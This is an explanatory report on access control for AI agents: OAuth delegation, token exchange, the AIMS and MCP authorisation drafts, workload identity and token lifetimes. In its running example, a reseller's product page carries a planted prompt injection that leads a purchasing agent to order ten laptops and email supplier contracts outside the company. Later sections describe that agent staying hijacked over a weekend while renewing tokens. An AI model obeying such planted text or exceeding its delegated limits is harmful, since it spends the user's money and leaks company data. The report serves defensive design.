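# Identity and access management for AI agents: behaviour-dependent permissions, time-limited secrets and multi-party authorisation

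## How access control works and what AI agents change

Identity and access management is the branch of computer security that controls who may use an organisation's systems and what they may do there. Administrators create accounts, set rules about what each account can reach, and keep records of who did what. These practices were developed for employees, whose duties change slowly, and for programs, whose code does the same thing every time it runs. An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through software tools. It differs from both employees and conventional programs. It picks its own steps, can pass work to other agents, and works fast enough that a permission that was right at login may be wrong a few minutes later.

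Engineers have proposed three extensions to deal with this: permissions that depend on what the agent has done and on the state of the system, passwords, keys and other secrets that expire soon after they are issued, and a requirement that several parties approve risky actions. The ideas are old. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), a tutorial that supplied much of the field's vocabulary, already mentions passwords with an expiry date, files that open only during weekday office hours, and files that can be changed only if two users agree.

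There is no settled way to apply such ideas to agents. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked industry and government a long list of open questions in a draft, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). The draft received over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026).

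### One login and one file request

An employee in a procurement department wants to open a supplier contract. To the organisation's computers, her digital identity is whatever distinguishes her from everyone else. NIST's *Glossary* defines it as one or more attributes that together describe a subject uniquely "within a given context". She types a user name, which only claims an identity, and then a password, which backs up the claim. In this second step, called authentication, she shows that she possesses and controls something the organisation has tied to her account.

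Her password is a secret, meaning any value that grants access to whoever can present or use it. A thief who has the password can get in too if the system requires nothing else. The API keys that programs present to online services are also secrets, as are the private keys they use to sign messages.

After login, an authorisation server sends her browser a token so that she does not have to retype her password for every file. A token is a digital credential that specifies what its holder may do, and OAuth is one standard for issuing them. The token has a scope, the set of operations and resources it covers. Hers might cover reading and editing files in the procurement folder, but not deleting them.

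When she clicks on the contract, her browser sends the request with the token, and the file server allows or refuses it. That decision is authorisation, which people often confuse with authentication. She can prove who she is and still be refused the payroll file. Either way, the server records the account, file, operation, time and outcome in its audit log.

The name on that line belongs to a principal, which is a person, organisation, program or agent that can hold permissions and be named in a log. Saltzer and Schroeder call the principal the "unit of accountability" in a computer system. On this view, whoever holds a permission also answers for its use, and much of the trouble with agents arises when one party holds the permission and another answers for its use.

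### Roles, attributes and capabilities

The file server needs a rule for deciding whether to grant a request. The simplest is an access control list, which names the principals who may use a particular file. Somebody has to decide beforehand whether to list each person, and each entry then stays until somebody remembers to remove it. Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues (2014), in *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations*, point out that users usually accumulate privileges over the years as a result.

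Role-based access control (RBAC) spares administrators some of this work. They attach permissions to a role, such as "procurement officer", and then assign people to it. RBAC suits organisations with stable job descriptions, though even these accumulate many roles. NIST's *Role Engineering and RBAC Standards* describes a European bank with more than 50,000 employees and 1,400 branches, where the project identified about 1,300 roles. The number grows further when access depends on more than a job title. If staff may open medical records only from certain places and only after recent privacy training, an administrator may end up creating a narrow role for every combination of conditions.

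Attribute-based access control decides whether to allow a request when it is made. It applies rules about the attributes of the requester, the attributes of the object, and conditions such as the time, the place or the current threat level. In an example from Hu and colleagues, one rule lets every nurse practitioner in the cardiology department view the records of heart patients. A new nurse practitioner gains access as soon as her department appears in her attributes, without any change to the rule.

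Attribute-based control is the conventional method closest to behaviour-dependent permissions, because its answer can change between one request and the next. The answer a behaviour-dependent permission gives depends on what the agent has done, what it is trying to do or the state of the system. But Hu and colleagues list requester attributes such as name, job function and training record, and define environment conditions as independent of the requester. A rule about an agent's last ten actions therefore needs someone to record those actions and supply them as input, which is what history-based rules are for.

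Saltzer and Schroeder describe a capability as an unforgeable ticket, which proves that whoever presents it may use the object named on it. A guard with an access control list identifies the requester and looks for their name on the list, while a guard who accepts capabilities checks only the ticket. This difference determines what happens when one program acts for somebody else.

### Least privilege and complete mediation

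Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight principles for designing protection, and two of them appear in nearly all the later work on agents. Least privilege means that every program and user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Its main purpose is to limit the damage from an accident or error, but it also leaves investigators fewer programs to examine when someone misuses a privilege.

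Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation is that "every access to every object must be checked for authority". This requires a reliable way to identify the source of each request. They also advise being suspicious of any design that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check, since the authority may have changed since then. Tokens partly work this way, because the authorisation server decides at login and other servers rely on that decision until the token expires or somebody cancels it.

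They also saw that withdrawing access can be difficult. If an owner withdraws a user's access while the user has the file open, letting the user finish may expose sensitive data, but cutting the user off at once may wreck legitimate work. They offered the principles as warnings, and a design that breaks one needs a careful second look.

### The purchasing agent

*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as ordinary software combined with one or more language models. A planner model breaks the user's task into steps, and an actor model, often the same one, carries them out by calling tools. Some tools only fetch information, such as a web search or a file reader. Others make changes, such as writing files, sending email or running commands. The results go back to the model, which may revise the plan.

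Suppose the procurement employee tells a purchasing agent to buy one laptop for at most $1,500 and to send the receipt to finance. To save time, she gives it full access to her account. The agent can now place orders well above $1,500, read every supplier contract and email anyone. Her limits on the number of items, the price and the recipient appear only in the model's input, not in the account's permissions.

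An agent receives text from other sources through the same input as its instructions. In a prompt injection, an attacker places text in material the agent reads, and the agent follows it as an instruction. Kim and colleagues distinguish a direct form, in which the attacker controls part of what the user submits, from an indirect form, in which the attacker plants the text on a web page or in a document that the agent will later retrieve. In the laptop case, a reseller could add a line to a product page telling purchasing software to order ten units and email the supplier contracts to an outside address.

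The model receives both the employee's request and the reseller's line as text. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, trace the difficulty to this mixing of instructions with outside observations, which conventional distributed systems keep separate. If the model follows the planted line, the shop and the mail server receive requests from a genuine account with a valid token, so neither has a basis for rejecting them.

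### The confused deputy

The same kind of failure happened long before language models. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy tells a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the programming language, and the staff gave it permission to write to any file in its directory, SYSX, so that it could save the statistics there.

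The company's billing file was in SYSX too. A user learned the file's name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX, the operating system let it open the file, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

The compiler held valid authority from both the user who ran it and the staff who had licensed it to write in SYSX. Nobody had stolen a password or forged anything, but the compiler could not specify which authority it was using for each file. Security engineers call this ambient authority, which a program exercises by making a request without specifying which permission is supposed to justify it.

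Hardy explains why the obvious fixes were inadequate. If the compiler refused every file name in SYSX, it would block users who had legitimate reasons to write there. If it refused only the name of the billing file, it would leave other sensitive files exposed, including any added later. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but soon found that some applications needed more than two.

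Hardy proposed using capabilities, which work like tickets for specific files. The compiler would hold a ticket for the statistics file, and the user would give it another for the output file. A user with no right to the billing file would have no ticket for that file to give the compiler.

An agent with an employee's whole account is a deputy with broad ambient authority, and Hardy's remedy partly applies to it. If the purchasing agent held only a ticket for a single order of up to $1,500 and another for one message to finance, the planted line about ten laptops would fail. It could still steer the agent towards a poor laptop or a dishonest seller at $1,499. The compiler's author had also fixed in the code which file each part of the program would write to, whereas an agent chooses which ticket to use while it is reading, so text can influence the choice.

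Zhou and Zhang separate the evidence that may inform a decision from the authority to make it. In their example, the user has already approved Alice as a recipient, and the agent can use a trusted directory to find her address. If a retrieved document contains an instruction to copy in Bob as well, that would be a new disclosure, which only someone with the authority to do so can approve.

### Three assumptions

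Conventional access control assumes that administrators can specify access needs in advance, that a person is responsible for each account, and that a program follows paths its author wrote. AI agents make all three assumptions less reliable.

Role-based access depends most heavily on knowing needs beforehand, because whoever assigns a role decides what its holder can do before any request arrives. Booth and colleagues ask how anyone can establish least privilege for an agent whose necessary actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". Zhou and Zhang argue that the permissions a task needs also depend on the plan the agent picks. To buy a laptop, the purchasing agent might compare prices in the company's approved catalogue or upload two years of invoices to an outside price-analysis service. An administrator who granted only the permissions needed for the upload would still have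 granted far more than the purchase requires.

In their notation, Π_q(*g*) is the set of plans that achieve goal *g* to quality *q*, *A*(π) is the set of permissions that plan π needs, and *G* is the set of permissions the agent currently holds. The agent should look for plans π in Π_q(*g*) such that *A*(π) ⊆ *G*, and prefer those that expose less. If it finds none, it can ask for a specific additional permission or propose a more modest result.

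A system could make *G* large at the start so that the agent never gets stuck, but South (2025) observes in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body, that such broad advance permission conflicts with least privilege. If the agent instead asks the user about every step, South expects people to face thousands of requests and start approving them by reflex.

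The assumption about accounts was never quite true, because programs have long had accounts of their own. Hu and colleagues note that people usually assume the requester is human, and add that a program must operate on behalf of a person or organisation. That worked when the program's owner could say what it would do. The purchasing agent, however, uses the employee's account, so if it orders ten laptops, the audit log will show the order as hers. South reports that agents often act indistinguishably from their users and argues for delegation instead, which means passing part of one principal's authority to another while both stay identifiable.

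Separate names in the log would show that the agent placed the order, but not what the employee had agreed to. Her click on a button marked "order" is a fairly clear record of her intention. But when she forwards a long email thread and asks the agent to deal with it, the agent has to infer what she wants and how far its authority extends, and an auditor may find no record of those limits. Booth and colleagues leave open how to link an agent's actions to a human's authorisation.

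A reviewer of conventional software can in principle read the code and list the calls it can make. An agent assembles its sequence of calls as it runs, which makes complete mediation harder to achieve than it looks. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent authorised to buy one item that delegates the job to two other agents and permits each to buy one. Each purchase passes its check, but the user ends up with two items.

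Retries can also break a shared limit of one purchase. If a shop's server doesn't respond, an ordinary program resends the same request with the same reference number, so the shop can discard the duplicate. An agent may instead try another shop or split the order, and the new requests won't have a matching reference number. Zhou and Zhang propose a common record in which an agent reserves the single permitted purchase before ordering. The reservation stays in place while the outcome is unknown.

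How badly the assumptions fail depends on the agent. Kim and colleagues place agents on a scale of flexibility, and where a developer has fixed the workflow, the assumption that a program follows known paths largely holds. South thinks present standards work well for agents that stay inside one organisation and act while the user waits, but fall short when agents cross organisational boundaries, keep running after the user has left, or serve several people at once. The purchasing agent has to deal with outside shops and may still be running after the employee has gone home. Her decision to hand over the whole account is a separate problem, which using a language model did not make necessary. A token with a narrower scope would have kept the agent away from the supplier contracts.

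## Standards for agent identity and delegation

OAuth already lets the procurement employee grant access to only part of her account. It is the standard that lets a calendar app, for example, read someone's email without learning the password. Most proposals for agent identity start from OAuth and disagree about how much more agents need.

### A token for the purchasing agent

The company first registers the purchasing agent with its authorisation server as a client, OAuth's word for software that requests access. When the employee sets the task, the agent sends her browser to that server with a request for permission to place orders and email finance. She logs in, sees what the agent is requesting, and approves or refuses. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), recommends a login that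 resists phishing, such as a passkey.

If the employee approves, the server sends her browser back to the agent with a one-time code. The agent presents the code to the server, authenticates with its own credential and receives an access token, without ever learning her password. Someone who copied the code from the browser could not redeem it without the agent's credential.

Many access tokens are JSON Web Tokens, which are signed sets of labelled fields. In Kasselman and colleagues' scheme, the field `sub` names the employee and `client_id` names the agent. Other fields specify the token's intended recipient, scope and expiry time. The ordering service verifies the signature, checks that the token names it as the recipient, and compares the request with the scope. Some authorisation servers instead issue opaque tokens, which the ordering service can interpret only by asking the authorisation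 server. This requires an extra call but reveals less about the employee to anyone who sees the token.

An OAuth token may allow an agent to do too much, because a scope such as "place orders" doesn't specify a quantity or price. An OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests lets a client request more specific permissions, so a company could define an order permission with fields for quantity and price. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post of August 2026, traces this extension to concerns about coarse, static scopes.

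A person or program still has to translate "buy one laptop for at most $1,500" into those fields. Kasselman and colleagues call the task, as the user words it, the agent's mission. They expect a planning step to translate the mission into access requests, but their draft doesn't specify how. If a language model does this and makes a mistake, the token will be valid but have the wrong limits, and the employee can catch the mistake only on the approval screen.

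She may also have to approve something partway through the task. Suppose the only suitable laptop costs $1,620 and the agent asks in its chat window whether to buy it. Under the draft, clicking "yes" is not enough. The agent must then get an authorisation from the server, which could, for example, send a request to her phone through a protocol called Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication. This keeps the decision out of an interface that the agent's own software controls. Kasselman and colleagues concede that the protocol is awkward to use for approvals that arise mid-task, and that this part needs more design work.

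Some agents don't act on behalf of a user. For example, an agent that checks stock levels every night can use OAuth's client credentials grant to obtain a token in its own name. The token doesn't identify an employee, so whoever operates the agent is accountable for its actions.

### Impersonation and delegation

The purchasing agent places its order through a company tool, which has to call a separate payment service. Kasselman and colleagues describe forwarding the agent's token to that service as an antipattern, because each service that receives the token is another place a thief could steal it from.

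The alternative is token exchange, in which the tool sends the token it received to the authorisation server and gets back a new one for the payment service. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones and colleagues, 2020), an IETF standard, describes the procedure. A request includes a subject token, which represents the person whose authority is being used, and may include an actor token, which represents whoever is using that authority.

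The server can then issue one of two kinds of token. Under impersonation, the new token names only the employee, so the payment service cannot distinguish the agent from her. Under delegation, the token names the employee in `sub` and the agent in `act`, so the log can show that the agent ordered ten laptops on her behalf.

| How the agent gets access | What the service sees | Who appears in the log |
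|---|---|---|
| The employee shares her password | Her ordinary login | The employee |
| Token exchange with impersonation | A token naming her | The employee |
| Token exchange with delegation | A token naming her and the agent | The agent, acting for the employee |

People often give agents their own personal and work credentials, which NIST describes as a routine way to connect agents to data and services. Running an agent on a laptop under the employee's user account has much the same effect. Businesses that serve consumers have a harder problem, since they don't control their customers' agents and may be unable to tell an agent from a customer. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body for login standards, is in the early stages of developing agent credentials that would link to a user's identity.

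Delegation does not stop prompt injection. If the agent follows the instruction the reseller planted and its token permits an order for ten laptops, the order goes through under both the agent's name and the employee's. But because the two are identified separately, the company can suspend the agent without locking the employee out, or give the agent a lower spending limit than hers. Investigators would also know to check what the agent had read before it placed the order.

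Several smaller programs may handle the order inside the payment service. Kasselman and colleagues recommend exchanging the access token for a transaction token, which records the amount and is valid only for that transaction. An attacker who found a transaction token in a crash report could not use it to raise the amount or start another order.

### How an agent proves what it is

The code exchange depended on the agent having its own credential. If that credential is a password in a configuration file, anyone who reads the file can pose as the agent. Cloud engineers had the same problem with ordinary programs and addressed it with workload identity. The platform confirms the identity of each workload, or piece of software running on it, so the software needs no stored password to get started.

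When the purchasing agent starts, it requests a credential from a local identity service. In a step called attestation, the service gets evidence of the agent's identity from the platform rather than from the agent itself. This evidence consists of the machine the program is running on, the software image the platform started it from, and the system account it runs under. The service compares the evidence with rules that an administrator wrote earlier, such as a rule that identifies this image, on these machines, as the purchasing agent.

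If they match, the service assigns the agent its identifier. Under the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone (SPIFFE), a widely used standard, the identifier looks like a web address, such as `spiffe://company.example/purchasing-agent`. Here, `company.example` is the trust domain, meaning the organisation or environment whose identity service certifies the identifier. SPIFFE identifiers are one version of a more general model from the IETF working group Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE).

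The service then issues a short-lived credential that ties the identifier to a cryptographic key. Anyone can see the identifier, but only software with the matching private key can prove that the identifier is its own. The service repeats its checks before renewing the credential.

The agent can prove that it holds the key while opening an encrypted connection, and the server proves its own identity in the same exchange. But many companies route traffic through proxies that end one encrypted connection and open another, so the final server can verify only the proxy's identity. Under WIMSE, the agent instead signs a small token, or parts of the request itself, so that the proof travels with the message. A thief could try to replay a signed message, so recipients also have to check its expiry time, its intended audience and whether they have seen it before.

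Attestation can show that the company's approved purchasing agent is running on an approved machine. But reading the reseller's page doesn't change the program, so ordinary attestation would give the agent the same identity even if the page had manipulated it. This limit matters more for agents than for other software. Kasselman and colleagues allow the identity service to consider an agent's "operational state" when it issues or renews a credential, but they don't require any particular check. Someone would have to supply evidence that the agent's behaviour had changed.

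### The AIMS draft

Kasselman and colleagues assemble these parts into a model they call the Agent Identity Management System (AIMS). The draft's six authors work for Defakto Security, AWS, Zscaler, Ping Identity, OpenAI and Okta. They treat an agent as a kind of workload, so agents can use the standards that workloads already use, and the draft introduces no new protocol.

AIMS is a stack in which each layer relies on the ones beneath it. The bottom layer is an identifier, followed by credentials, the process of issuing them, authentication and authorisation. The next layer monitors the agent and changes its access in response. Policy and compliance apply to the whole stack. Because each layer relies on those below, a careful authorisation rule for the purchasing agent achieves little if six programs share the agent's key.

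In IETF documents, MUST in capitals marks a requirement, and SHOULD marks a recommendation that implementers may depart from for good reason. Under AIMS, every agent MUST have exactly one WIMSE identifier, and its credentials MUST have an expiry time. The language model MUST NOT have access to any credentials. Surrounding software attaches them to requests instead, so a planted instruction cannot make the model reveal them.

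Kasselman and colleagues reject static API keys as a form of agent identity because the keys carry no information about who is using them, usually last a long time and are hard to replace. They propose a short-lived credential backed by a private key. An agent can exchange this credential for another type when it must work with an older system.

The monitoring layer comes closest to behaviour-dependent permissions. Services can subscribe to security alerts through the OpenID Shared Signals Framework, a standard for reporting events such as a cancelled session or a raised risk level. A service that is alerted that the purchasing agent has become risky should reduce the agent's access or repeat the policy check, the decision made outside the model about whether an action may proceed. It MUST NOT keep using a remembered approval after an alert has withdrawn it. This partly addresses Saltzer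 and Schroeder's concern about remembered checks, but only once somebody has noticed a problem and sent the alert. The draft leaves each organisation to decide what counts as risky.

The IETF lists version 03 of the draft by Kasselman and colleagues, the last under its original name, as dated 6 July 2026. The WIMSE working group has since adopted the draft, meaning that it has agreed to work on the text, and has replaced it with draft-ietf-wimse-aims. The new document is still a draft, and the group can change any of these requirements.

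In *Workload Authorization Grant*, Carleton (2026), who works at Anthropic, adapts AIMS to platforms that host many agents for each customer. The platform gives each agent an identifier and never reassigns it, so an old log entry cannot point to a newer agent. The platform also signs a statement about the agent, which the agent exchanges for an access token. A service has to establish trust in the platform's signing keys only once, not for every agent.

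### The Model Context Protocol

AIMS describes how agents could identify themselves to tools in general. Many agents connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in late 2024. A company can put an MCP server in front of its ordering system, and any agent that supports the protocol can find and use what the server offers.

The first version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) had no standard method of authorisation. The March 2025 revision added an optional one based on OAuth. MCP servers were also expected to be authorisation servers or act in place of one, so a team that only wanted to publish an ordering tool also had to handle logins and tokens.

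The June 2025 revision separated these jobs. An MCP server became an ordinary protected service that tells clients which authorisation server to use. Clients also had to specify which MCP server a token was for. Otherwise, a malicious server could reuse a token it had received from an agent at the company's ordering server.

The company had registered its purchasing agent in advance, but an agent that discovers a new tool during a task has no earlier relationship with the tool's authorisation server. To address this, the November 2025 revision of MCP favours a method in which the client publishes a description of itself at a web address and uses that address as its identifier. The authorisation server can fetch the description when the agent first contacts it. OAuth remains the basis of MCP authorisation in the revision of 28 July 2026.

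Enterprise-managed authorisation, an extension to MCP, lets the employer, instead of the employee, decide which tools an agent may connect to. The employee would normally approve each connection separately, but with the extension she logs in once through the company's identity provider, the service that handles staff logins. The agent's software then sends the identity provider proof of that login and requests access to the ordering server. If company policy permits the connection, the provider issues a signed grant, which the software exchanges for an access token at the ordering server's authorisation server.

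The employee sees fewer approval screens, which reduces the risk of consent fatigue, and an administrator can cut off a tool for everyone at once. But the company approves the connection before anyone knows what the agent will order, so the $1,500 limit has to come from another mechanism.

MCP also has a feature called elicitation, which lets a tool's server ask the user for more information during a task. NIST points out that a server could ask for the user's password this way, which would bring back the impersonation that OAuth was supposed to remove. The protocol's guidance warns against using elicitation for sensitive information.

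### NIST's project

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence builds example systems from commercial products and publishes guides to them. Booth and colleagues proposed such a project for agents in a February 2026 concept paper and took comments until 2 April. They listed standards the project might use, including OAuth, SPIFFE, MCP and a standard for creating and removing accounts across many systems at once. A company could use this last standard to remove an agent's accounts when its owner leaves.

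The paper leaves open whether the information attached to an agent's identity should be fixed or change with each task. AIMS addresses part of this question by combining a stable identifier with credentials that keep changing. An organisation must still decide what the identifier refers to. If one identifier covers all of a company's purchasing software, a log cannot distinguish the copy that bought a laptop on Monday from the copy that emailed contracts on Tuesday. If each copy gets its own identifier, the company must keep records of thousands of agents that existed for a few minutes.

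Booth and colleagues restrict the first phase to agents inside enterprises, and suggest office work, security analysis and software development as cases. They postpone external agents from untrusted sources. This is a sensible way to get something built, but it excludes the reseller's agent and every other unknown external agent that the purchasing agent may deal with.

*Back to the Future* draws on the comments NIST received. It lists bad habits that agents have revived: shared credentials, long-lived keys, broad access, running agents under local user accounts, and relying too much on human approval. NIST thinks the essential tools for avoiding them already exist, although the standards will have to develop further. The paper ends by advising organisations to examine their existing identity systems before adding agents, because agents will make any weaknesses worse.

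In September, NIST and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency finalised token security recommendations for federal agencies and cloud providers, covering how tokens are issued, verified and revoked (Jadhav, 2026, *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*). The follow-up announced in the August post, on principles for durable agent design, appeared on 27 October (Booth, 2026, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*). These posts are advice and impose no duties on companies. The example system is further off, since the NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still lists the draft project description as forthcoming.

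### Three ways to build it

AIMS and NIST both favour combining existing standards and filling the gaps as they appear. The main advantage of this approach is that companies already run much of the necessary software.

Before South's white paper found present standards inadequate once agents cross organisational boundaries, South, Marro and colleagues had proposed an extension in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025). Their proposal keeps OAuth and its companion login standard, OpenID Connect, and adds credentials designed for agents. One token identifies the user, and another describes the agent. A delegation token links the two and states what the user has authorised the agent to do. The purchasing agent could show this token to a shop, which could then check that a real person stood behind the order and what limits she had set. They also propose translating permissions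 from ordinary language into rules that an auditor can inspect, a step that AIMS leaves out.

The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, takes a similar approach in its submission to NIST, *Human Anchored Intent Bound Delegation for AI Agents*. The submission combines delegation that begins with a human, a record of what that human intended, and attenuation at each step. The foundation presents this as a way to fit known methods together rather than as a new method.

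In *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025), Huang and colleagues argue that OAuth and similar protocols are fundamentally inadequate for large groups of short-lived agents that depend on each other. They would give each agent a decentralised identifier, and the agent's controller could prove ownership of it with a cryptographic key instead of relying on a central identity provider. Signed statements from other parties, called verifiable credentials, would describe the agent's origin, abilities and permitted behaviour. The framework also includes a directory for finding agents and a shared layer for enforcing policy and cancelling access across different protocols.

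Even in a decentralised system, the company has to decide whether to believe whoever signed a credential stating that a reseller's agent is honest. The IETF's *Agent Identity Registry* (2026), an individual draft, proposes new infrastructure for such a system. Several registrars would compete to enrol agents. Agents with security hardware would get the highest trust tier, and software-only agents could take part at a lower one. Somebody would have to run this infrastructure, and shops would have to decide what to let agents in each tier do.

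### Three agents and ten laptops

These designs have more difficulty with a chain of agents than with a single agent. Suppose the employee asks her purchasing agent, A, for one laptop. A passes the job to agent B, run by a price-comparison company. B passes it to agent C, which belongs to a reseller. C charges the purchase to the employee's company through its payment service, and ten laptops arrive instead of one.

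With existing standards, A can obtain a signed grant from its own authorisation server and present it to B's server, which issues a token that B's service accepts. B can do the same with C. Each server has to accept the previous server's claims about the employee as true. This is realistic between companies that have a contract, but less so with a reseller that B has only just found.

Token exchange can record the whole chain in the final token, with the employee as the subject, C as the current actor, and B and then A nested inside. However, Jones and colleagues specify that a service should base its decision on the subject and the current actor, and treat earlier actors as information only. If the company has banned the comparison service, the ban therefore has to be enforced earlier, when an authorisation server decides whether to issue the next token, and not by the payment service checking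 the nested fields for B.

Kasselman and colleagues require each log entry to include the agent, the person it acts for, the action, the decision and a reference number for the request, but they only recommend that operators be able to reconstruct a whole chain. In this example, three businesses hold the records, so an investigator needs all three to cooperate and to have kept the reference numbers consistent. Privacy rules make reconstruction harder. The draft forbids exposing the user's identity to unrelated services, so the reseller may know the employee only by a code that her own company can interpret.

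Even a complete list of names would not show which agent was at fault. A may have misread her request and asked B for ten, B may have received an order for one and changed it, or C may have received a limit of one and ignored it. The list would be the same in all three cases. To tell them apart, an investigator needs to know what limits each agent received and passed on.

The delegation token in South, Marro and colleagues' design is useful because it includes the limits. If agent A gives agent B a signed permission for one laptop, and B gives agent C a signed permission for ten, the signatures show where the number changed. C's server could also have rejected the second permission for exceeding the first, provided that it received both. The composed approach is weakest when C has to verify B and their operators have no previous relationship. Huang and colleagues' framework would help with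 this, but it would also need a signed record of the limits, because verifying B's identity would not show that B had passed on the right number.

Because an agent cannot pay for nine unwanted laptops, "B is accountable" has to mean in practice that the comparison company is accountable. This requires a contract or law that makes the company answerable for what its agent does, and an identifier that reliably links the agent to the company. A token cannot make the company accountable. The employee's firm chose to deploy A and allowed it to use outside agents, so the firm may have to pay the reseller first and then try to recover the money. Standards can supply evidence for that dispute, but they don't decide its outcome.

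The case for combining existing standards is strong inside one company, where a single employer operates all three agents and keeps all the logs. Signed limits of the kind South, Marro and colleagues propose would be worth adding between companies that have contracts with each other. The argument for new infrastructure rests mostly on agents whose operators have no existing relationship. A representative of the company Hushmesh made that argument more generally in a comment on NIST's August post, saying that anyone who relies on an agent also relies on the administrators, keys and policy systems behind it, and that these dependencies accumulate as agents from different organisations work together. The dependencies are real, though Hushmesh has an interest in the conclusion because it is developing its own alternative.

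### What specifications can settle

A specification can define correct behaviour precisely enough for others to test it. An examiner can check whether a credential has an expiry time, or whether a service still accepts a token that was revoked after an alert. A specification can also let products from different companies work together. If a purchasing agent and an ordering service use the same field for the agent's name, the log will name the agent correctly without any coordination between their developers.

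Publishing a standard does not ensure that people will use it. OAuth 2.0 dates from 2012, yet in 2026 NIST was still finding API keys in configuration files and agents that held passwords. In its comments to NIST, the OpenID Foundation (2026) described a mismatch between the detailed control that people expect when they connect agents to their systems and an identity infrastructure that is "still maturing in its use and deployment". NIST suspects that consumers will keep sharing passwords unless the secure method is also convenient.

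Conformance also does not show that a company will have fewer incidents. A purchasing agent could meet every requirement in AIMS, with a verified identity, a short-lived credential and both names in the log, and still order the wrong laptop from a dishonest seller because of something it read. Kasselman and colleagues give reasons to expect short-lived credentials to limit the damage from theft, but their draft contains no measurements of whether they do.

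## Time-limited secrets: expiry, narrowing, custody and revocation

Short-lived credentials limit the damage from a copied token because the thief loses access when it expires. They help less against an attacker who controls the agent, because that attacker can keep obtaining new ones.

### The life of a secret

Suppose the company first connects its purchasing agent to the ordering service with a static API key, which never expires. An administrator generates the key on the service's website and pastes it into a configuration file, and the agent's software sends it with every request. The administrator should replace the key from time to time, which is called rotation. But cancelling the old key breaks every program that still uses it, so she has to find them all first. Copies of the key also accumulate, and NIST warns that people often leave keys and tokens unprotected in logs and markdown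 files.

A secret generated for one task expires much sooner. When the employee asks for a laptop, the agent's software proves its identity to the authorisation server and receives a token that lets it place orders for 15 minutes. The software keeps the token in memory, attaches it to the order and then lets it expire, so nobody has to remember to cancel it. If the task takes longer, the software obtains a replacement shortly before the token expires.

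Each renewal repeats the identity check. In the scheme Kasselman and colleagues describe, the result can affect whether the agent gets a new credential, what that credential contains and how long it lasts. They also argue that automatic renewal removes the risk of outages from expired credentials, but this is true only while the issuing service works. If that service fails for 20 minutes, every agent with a 15-minute token will lose access.

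### How long a stolen token works

If a token lasts for a time *L* and a thief copies it at a random moment, the time left is equally likely to be anything from zero to *L*. On average it is *L*/2. A thief who makes ten calls a second could therefore expect the following:

| Lifetime | Average time left | Calls in that time |
|---|---|---|
| One year | About 182 days | About 158 million |
| One day | 12 hours | 432,000 |
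| One hour | 30 minutes | 18,000 |
| 15 minutes | 7.5 minutes | 4,500 |

The 15-minute token reduces average exposure by a factor of about 35,000 compared with the one-year key, but 4,500 calls may still be enough to download every supplier contract. The average also depends on how the secret is stolen. A 15-minute token found in last week's log has already expired, but malicious software on the agent's machine can copy each token as it arrives and use it for the full 15 minutes.

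The company may also notice the theft and cancel the token. If it takes time *D* after the theft to do so, the average exposure is *D* − *D*²/2*L* when *D* is shorter than *L*, and *L*/2 otherwise. Cancelling a one-year key one day after the theft cuts the average exposure from 182 days to about one day. A 15-minute token would already have expired by then, so cancelling it would achieve nothing. Short lifetimes therefore matter most to organisations that are slow to detect theft or cannot cancel a token.

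*Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), the draft of NIST guidance finalised in September 2026, makes a similar trade-off. It sets a baseline lifetime for tokens but allows some flexibility for organisations that can revoke them or detect a compromise. It also recommends lifetimes for the signing keys that authorisation servers use to issue tokens. A thief who steals one of these keys can forge tokens with any expiry time, so short token lifetimes offer no protection. To limit the damage, the draft advises restricting how widely systems trust each key.

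### Proof of possession

API keys and ordinary tokens are bearer credentials, which work for anyone who has a copy. Under proof of possession, the sender must also show that it has a particular private key. One method is an OAuth extension called Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP). The agent's software creates a key pair, and the authorisation server ties the token to the public key. For every request, the software signs a short statement with the private key, containing the request's method and address, the time and a unique number. The ordering service refuses the token if the statement is missing or doesn't match. Mutual TLS similarly ties the token to the certificate the agent uses when it opens an encrypted connection.

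With either method, a thief who finds the token in a log cannot use it without the private key. Kasselman and colleagues suggest protecting that key with dedicated hardware where available. The hardware makes the key difficult to copy but still signs whatever the agent's software sends it.

This is why neither expiry nor proof of possession stops a hijacked agent. Suppose the purchasing agent reads the reseller's planted instruction at 6 p.m. on Friday and follows it until somebody checks the logs at 8 a.m. on Monday. Over those 62 hours, the agent's software can obtain 248 successive tokens. It attaches them to the calls the model requests and signs each proof correctly. The agent also still passes any identity check that covers only the program and the machine.

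The authorisation server could refuse to renew the token after a deadline for the whole task, such as one hour for buying a laptop, or if a monitoring system reported unusual behaviour. Until it refuses, the possible damage depends on what each token allows.

### Restrictions that a recipient cannot remove

Attenuation limits that damage by narrowing a credential as it passes from one holder to the next. With token exchange, an agent has to contact the authorisation server to get a narrower token. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) introduces a credential that its holder can narrow without contacting anyone.

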